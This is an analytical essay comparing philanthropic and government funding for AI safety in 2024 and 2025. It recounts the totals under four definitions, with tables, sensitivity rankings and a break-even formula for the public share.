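Large estimates of future giving cover far more than AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the value of leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Stan's figure of $40 billion a year, which depends on two stock market listings, probably covers a similar range of causes. One percent of $37 billion would give AI safety $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Ten percent, the share of effective altruist giving that 80,000 Hours estimated went to AI in 2019, would give it $3.7 billion a year.

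There is some reason to doubt that pledges will be fulfilled. AsiaOne reported that Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Transformer found that potential recipients were still thinking about FTX. The comparison is imperfect because FTX's donations came from one fraudulent company, while Anthropic's founders own shares that they will be able to sell on a public market. Both cases show why it is risky for a nonprofit to hire staff based on a pledge.

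Even completed gifts may take years to reach researchers. Employees can give shares to a donor-advised fund, Anthropic matches these gifts with additional shares, and the employee can recommend grants from the fund at any time. In a hypothetical example, an employee pledges $10 million and transfers $1 million of it to the fund, Anthropic matches the transfer with another $1 million, and the fund grants $200,000 to an alignment nonprofit. Only the $200,000 grant is philanthropic funding for AI safety. Adding up the pledge, transfer, match and grant would give $12.2 million, or 61 times as much.

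Undercounting is also likely. Donor-advised funds do not have to name the donor who recommended a grant, so people tracking the field could easily miss smaller gifts from Anthropic staff. Tallies for 2027 may therefore overstate the total if they rely on pledges and understate it if they rely on foundations' lists of grants.

### Philanthropy or industry

A sceptic could object to counting the OpenAI Foundation's grants as philanthropy, because the Foundation is not clearly independent of OpenAI. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring. They are responsible for both the charity and a company whose value determines how much the charity can spend, so they might avoid funding research that could embarrass OpenAI or strengthen the case for expensive regulation.

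An agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to appoint one more director from outside the company's board. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy on its grant to OpenAI. His appointment adds to the Foundation's expertise in AI safety, but the two directors who are not on the company's board cannot outvote the nine who are.

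Counting all money that originated in AI companies as industry funding would avoid the problem, but this rule would be hard to apply consistently. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops AI models. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, though a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. A strict rule might therefore count Coefficient Giving's grants as industry funding, leaving hardly any philanthropic funding to compare with government funding.

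Who controls the money seems a better test of whether it is philanthropic than where it came from. Anthropic's founders would be giving away their own property, so their grants would be philanthropic even if all the money came from the company's shares. The planned Public Benefit Fund is harder to classify in advance because it could be an independent foundation or an arm of the company.

Anthropic's matching gifts resemble tax relief, since the employee chooses the cause but someone else pays part of the cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that Anthropic disclosed to prospective investors a non-cash expense for charitable giving. A careful tally would list the matching money separately, as it would tax relief. Joint funds also need to be divided between companies and philanthropy. Philanthropic partners helped AI companies set up the Frontier Model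 Forum's AI Safety Fund, so part of its $10 million should count as philanthropic, although McAleese and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* both count it as company money.

Whether the OpenAI Foundation counts as philanthropy or industry makes little difference to the public share for 2026. Suppose Coefficient Giving provides $1 billion, the Foundation provides $250 million, and the only public money is the $90 million for the British and American institutes. The public share is 7% if the Foundation counts as philanthropy and 8% if it counts as industry. The choice would become important if the Foundation or the Anthropic donors started giving several billion dollars a year to AI safety.

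### The broad definition for foundations

Governments look like much larger funders under the broad definition because it includes their research on trustworthy AI. Foundations also fund work on the harms of present-day AI, usually under headings such as human rights or social justice, but tallies of AI safety grants tend to leave it out.

According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*, the fund worked with 17 funding partners to support 60 organisations and 14 fellows across 27 countries. Some of them brought court cases, wrote guides for policymakers or documented harm to marginalised groups. More than half of the organisations it supports work on social or environmental justice. Few of them would appear in a search for AI safety organisations.

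Not all of this fits the broad definition. An investigation of a biased welfare algorithm fits because it concerns fairness, but a campaign against the market power of large technology companies mostly does not. Research on AI and employment also falls outside it. If a tally includes the OpenAI Foundation's jobs programme anyway, it should also include government spending on research into AI's effect on work.

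Widening the definition of AI safety funding for governments but not for foundations can noticeably raise the public share. For 2025, the British and American institutes' $101 million and Coefficient Giving's $351 million give a public share of 22%. Adding $100 million a year for the NSF's research on trustworthy AI, roughly the middle of the range that the Federation of American Scientists' findings imply, raises it to 36%. If foundations also spent a hypothetical $100 million on comparable work, the correct public share under the broad definition would be 31%.

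Foundations would need to spend about $350 million a year on such work to bring the government share back down to 22%. That seems a lot for fairness, privacy and similar subjects alone, so the broad definition probably raises the government share even when it applies to both sides, though applying it only to governments exaggerates the increase.

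## One year counted under four rules

The best year for a recount is 2024, because a partial breakdown of Coefficient Giving's grants by type of work exists for that year. Public records are better for 2025, when DSIT listed AISI's budget separately, but philanthropic records are harder to use. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts 226 grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and nobody has published a breakdown of them by type of work.

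The recount uses four rules, each wider than the one before:

- research grants: money for outside teams to do technical research under the narrow definition
- all technical work: research grants, plus evaluation and research by a funder's own staff
- the whole narrow field: all technical work, plus governance and field-building
- the broad definition: the whole narrow field, plus other research on trustworthy AI.

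The results are new calculations, not published estimates, and several of the splits behind them are assumptions. To approximate money paid in 2024, they again spread Open Philanthropy's awards over three years. Three of its 2025 grants suggest that three years is about right. It recommended $28.7 million over three years for research and other work at the nonprofit FAR.AI (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*), $6.65 million over two years for FAR.AI's events and outreach (Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*), and $11.5 million over two years for a think tank (Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*). The grants total $46.8 million and pay out $18.6 million a year, so they last about two and a half years on average.

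### Research grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* counted $62.1 million in technical grants, excluding evaluations, in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023. It projected that the 2024 total would be 83% below 2022's, which implies $10.6 million. Transformer's figure of roughly $12 million for alignment and oversight projects in 2024 is close. If each award from 2022 to 2024 were paid in equal parts over three years, starting in the year it was made, $38.7 million would have been paid in 2024.

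This includes field-building, which the research rule excludes, so the low estimate counts only half of it. Even half may be too high, because the post's author concluded that very few of the technical grants were directly about making AI systems aligned or controllable.

The other philanthropic funders in McAleese's 2024 table gave $24.7 million. The table omits two funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, which was therefore probably no more than about $30 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had raised $30 million over three years, an average of $10 million a year. Some of this money may already be counted under other funders' names, so only the high estimate includes it. No source breaks down these funders' grants by type of work, so the low estimate assumes that a quarter went to technical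 research and the high estimate assumes half. Philanthropic research grants then total $26 million to $71 million.

Governments paid much less under this rule. Spread over three years, the NSF's first round of safety awards comes to $3.6 million a year. Taxpayers paid about 75% of that, and only two of the 11 projects clearly fit the narrow definition, so the public total is $0.5 million a year. Including every project and a full year of the second round raises the total to $5 million.

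ARIA spent £31 million on R&D across all its programmes in 2024–25. If Safeguarded AI received between a tenth and a third of that, it adds $4 million to $13 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $74 million for the whole programme, which would be $18.5 million a year if spread over four years, but one programme is unlikely to have taken nearly half of the agency's research spending.

AISI also offered outside grants in 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* described grants for research on protecting society from AI's effects, including systemic risks. In October, a minister told Parliament that each project could receive up to £200,000 (Parallel Parliament). Much of this research probably fits only the broad definition, and AISI may have paid out little of the money by the end of the year. The high estimate includes a quarter of the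 £8.5 million, and the low estimate includes none.

Public research grants therefore total $4 million to $21 million. Even the high figure is below the low figure for philanthropy.

### Evaluation, governance and field-building

Counting evaluation and in-house research adds the safety institutes. AISI's estimated spending for 2024 was $26 million to $63 million. The US institute had up to $10 million, and since it was new, the low estimate assumes it spent half. The high estimate also includes one year of the Canadian, Australian and EU AI Office budgets listed in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which total $22 million. That is generous, because some of these bodies were barely running in 2024 or had not opened. The public total rises to between $35 million and $112 million.

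This change adds much less to the philanthropic total. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants for 2024 at about $28 million. Subtracting the $10.6 million for work other than evaluation leaves about $17 million. The low estimate assumes a third of this reached recipients in 2024, and the high estimate assumes all of it did. Adding a tenth of the other funders' money for evaluation brings the philanthropic total to between $34 million and $95 million.

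This rule slightly favours governments. AISI's published budget does not separate technical staff from its policy, operations and strategy teams, so the recount includes AISI's policy staff but excludes foundations' grants to policy think tanks.

Adding governance and field-building removes that inconsistency. The public total stays the same because the institutes' budgets already cover their policy work. That total leaves out spending on officials elsewhere in government who worked on the risks of advanced AI, but no published budget identifies that spending.

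Philanthropic funding rises a lot, to between $86 million and $179 million. The low estimate starts with McAleese's count of Open Philanthropy's awards, which gives $61 million for 2024 when the awards are spread over three years. The other funders in his table bring the total to $86 million. The high estimate uses Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024, which raises the spread figure to $96 million. Coefficient Giving does not mention policy in that total, so the estimate adds $18 million, the amount *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives for governance in 2023. All the other funders, including Longview, bring the total to $179 million.

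One comparison suggests that $179 million is too low. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic funding for climate at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropy gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The philanthropic money identified here comes to only about $251 million, even when counted as commitments.

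The article appealed for new donors, so exaggerating how much money the field already had would have served no obvious purpose. But it doesn't list the grants behind the comparison, and "about 20 times" may be a loose rounding. If $450 million is right for the narrow definition, governments provided at most 20% of the total in 2024, far less than philanthropy.

### The broad definition

The broad definition adds part of general government AI research. According to Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), the NSF had $494 million for core AI research in the 2025 financial year and DARPA had $314 million. The Federation of American Scientists put the NSF figure at nearly $800 million, which may include research only partly about AI.

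Counting 10% of Granted AI's figures for the NSF and DARPA adds $81 million. That percentage is the bottom of the Federation's 10–15% range for trustworthy AI. It seems plausible for DARPA too, because DARPA's part, $31 million, is close to the $36.4 million that its Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes had in 2019.

The high estimate uses 15% and the larger NSF figure, and includes some British and European research. In an October 2024 answer, the minister put funding for AI research at UK Research and Innovation at more than £1 billion, but didn't say over how many years. Spreading £1 billion over five years and counting 15% of it adds $38 million a year. The Horizon Europe topic on trustworthy AI adds another $10 million if its projects last four years. The broad public total is between $116 million and $322 million after subtracting the NSF safety programme, which the narrow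 total already includes.

The corresponding philanthropic total is very uncertain. The low estimate stays at $86 million, which is surely too low because the grant tallies leave out foundations' broader work. The high estimate uses the $450 million implied by the climate comparison, on the assumption that the comparison covers more kinds of work than the tallies.

### The four results

In the table below, the lowest public share combines the low public total with the high philanthropic total, and the highest does the reverse. The midpoint share, which uses the middle of each range, is convenient for comparing rules but isn't a best estimate.

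| Rule | Public | Philanthropic | Public share | Midpoint share | Larger sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | $4–21 million | $26–71 million | 6–45% | 21% | Philanthropy |
| All technical work | $35–112 million | $34–95 million | 27–77% | 53% | Ranges overlap |
| Whole narrow field | $35–112 million | $86–179 million | 16–57% | 36% | Ranges overlap, but probably philanthropy |
| Broad definition | $116–322 million | $86–450 million | 20–79% | 45% | Ranges overlap |

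No rule puts governments ahead across the whole range of estimates. At the midpoint, philanthropy has a clear lead until evaluation is counted, which puts governments narrowly ahead. Adding governance and field-building puts philanthropy ahead again. Under the whole-field rule, governments would lead only if AISI spent close to the high estimate and philanthropy close to the low one.

At the midpoints, the broad definition narrows the gap between the two sectors but does not change which is larger. This result depends on the high estimate for philanthropy. If foundations gave $100 million to broad work on top of the $132 million midpoint for the narrow field, the public share would be 49%.

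### The break-even fraction

A reader who rejects the 10–15% estimate can instead ask how much general AI research would have to count for governments to match philanthropy. Let N be public money under a narrower rule, B the budget of broad public programmes, and f the fraction of B that counts as safety. With philanthropic money P held fixed, the two sectors are equal when N + fB = P, so

f = (P − N) / B

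The midpoints for the whole narrow field give P = $132 million and N = $74 million. The NSF and DARPA figures from Granted AI give B = $808 million. The break-even fraction is (P − N) / B = $58 million / $808 million, or about 7%. If the philanthropic total is left unchanged, governments were ahead in 2024 if more than about 7% of the two agencies' AI research funding counts as safety.

In the Federation's breakdown by subject, robustness and safety received about 6% of the NSF directorate's AI money, and interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Counting robustness and interpretability but not fairness or privacy gives 8%, just enough to put governments ahead of philanthropy, while counting only robustness leaves philanthropy slightly ahead.

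The break-even fraction is sensitive to the estimates of philanthropic funding (P) and narrow public funding (N). With the high estimate of P and the low estimate of N, it is 18%, more than the Federation found. With the low estimate of P and the high estimate of N, it is negative, because governments already spend more than philanthropy before any general research is counted.

B is also uncertain, partly because Granted AI's figures are for a financial year that began in October 2024. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* found that unclassified federal funding for AI and information technology grew by 6% a year from 2021 to 2025. Reducing B by one year's growth raises the break-even fraction only from 7.2% to 7.6%. Setting B to the whole $3.3 billion that Granted AI gives for federal AI research lowers the fraction to 1.8%. However, the Federation's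 percentages may not apply to agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, which probably spend much of their AI money on medical uses.

If foundations gave an extra amount W to broad work, the formula becomes

f = (P + W − N) / B

Each extra $8 million from foundations raises the break-even fraction by about one percentage point. The fraction would be 20% if foundations had given $100 million. It would equal the 10–15% of NSF and DARPA research that counts as trustworthy AI if they had given only $23 million to $63 million.

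If philanthropy spent $450 million, matching it would take an implausible 47% of the two agencies' AI budgets, or a plausible 11% of the whole federal AI budget. Foundations' spending under the broad definition therefore affects the comparison about as much as the government budgets do, and much less is known about it.

### Commitments instead of payments

Counting commitments changes the result for research grants. Open Philanthropy's awards for technical research had fallen to between $10.6 million and $12 million, so the philanthropic total drops to between $17 million and $44 million. The public total depends on whether ARIA's $74 million counts as a 2024 commitment. It is about $1 million if it excludes ARIA and AISI's outside grants and includes only the clearly relevant NSF projects, and $92 million if it includes ARIA, AISI's outside grants and all of the NSF's second round. The public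 and philanthropic ranges now overlap, so the one firm result in the main table no longer holds.

The effect on the whole narrow field is much smaller because the changes in the two sectors' totals partly cancel out. Coefficient Giving's full $168 million counts in 2024, which raises the philanthropic total to between $88 million and $251 million. The government total gains the full Canadian and ARIA commitments but loses most of AISI's funding, because the UK government announced the £100 million in 2023. AISI, the largest public body in the field, would contribute only its £8.5 million grant scheme.

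### Leaving out the United Kingdom

The next table compares midpoint shares under both tests. The last column removes British public money but keeps all philanthropic money.

| Rule | Payments | Commitments | Payments without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 21% | 60% | 5% |
| All technical work | 53% | 60% | 25% |
| Whole narrow field | 36% | 32% | 14% |
| Broad definition | 45% | 45% | 36% |

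Without the UK, public money for the whole narrow field was at most $37 million, less than half the lowest philanthropic total, so philanthropy was clearly ahead under this rule as well as for research grants. Even with evaluation counted and governance excluded, the highest public figure was only just above the lowest philanthropic one. The public total under the broad definition depends less on the UK because much of it comes from American research agencies.

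### A check against 2025

A rough count for 2025 helps show whether 2024 was unusual. Coefficient Giving's awards, spread over three years, come to $188 million. The other funders in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $154 million. That includes $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which seems to cover all causes, since *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI at 86% of about $34 million. Counting only the fund's AI share brings total philanthropic funding to about $336 million.

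In 2025, the British and American institutes had about $101 million. Adding the same allowances as in 2024 for other countries, the NSF and ARIA brings the public total to about $134 million, or 29% of funding for the narrow field. AISI's budget rose, but philanthropy grew faster, so choosing 2024 gives governments a somewhat larger share than choosing 2025 would.

### Which choices matter most

The following table changes one choice at a time and ranks the choices by how far they move the midpoint share. Unless otherwise noted, the starting point is the whole narrow field counted by payments.

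| Choice | Public share before and after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Count commitments for research grants | 21% to 60% | 39 |
| Add evaluation and in-house research to research grants | 21% to 53% | 32 |
| Apply the broad definition to governments only | 36% to 62% | 26 |
| Leave out the UK | 36% to 14% | 22 |
| Add governance and field-building to all technical work | 53% to 36% | 17 |
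| Use the high instead of the low estimate of AISI's spending | 30% to 41% | 11 |
| Apply the broad definition to both sectors | 36% to 45% | 9 |
| Use Coefficient Giving's total instead of McAleese's | 41% to 34% | 7 |
| Count 2025 instead of 2024 | 36% to 29% | 7 |
| Count commitments for the whole narrow field | 36% to 32% | 4 |

Counting commitments has both the largest and the smallest effect. It matters most when a rule leaves only a few grants, because one large programme such as ARIA's can then outweigh everything else. Its first place depends on the year in which ARIA's programme is counted, so it is less secure than evaluation's second place. Including evaluation has a large effect whichever year is used for ARIA, because it adds AISI's whole budget.

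The broad definition changes the share almost three times as much when it applies only to governments, and that is the only case in which it puts governments ahead at the midpoint.

Some problems in classifying individual programmes barely affect the overall public share. For example, crediting the NSF with the money Open Philanthropy gave to their joint programme would raise the public share for the whole narrow field by less than half a percentage point.
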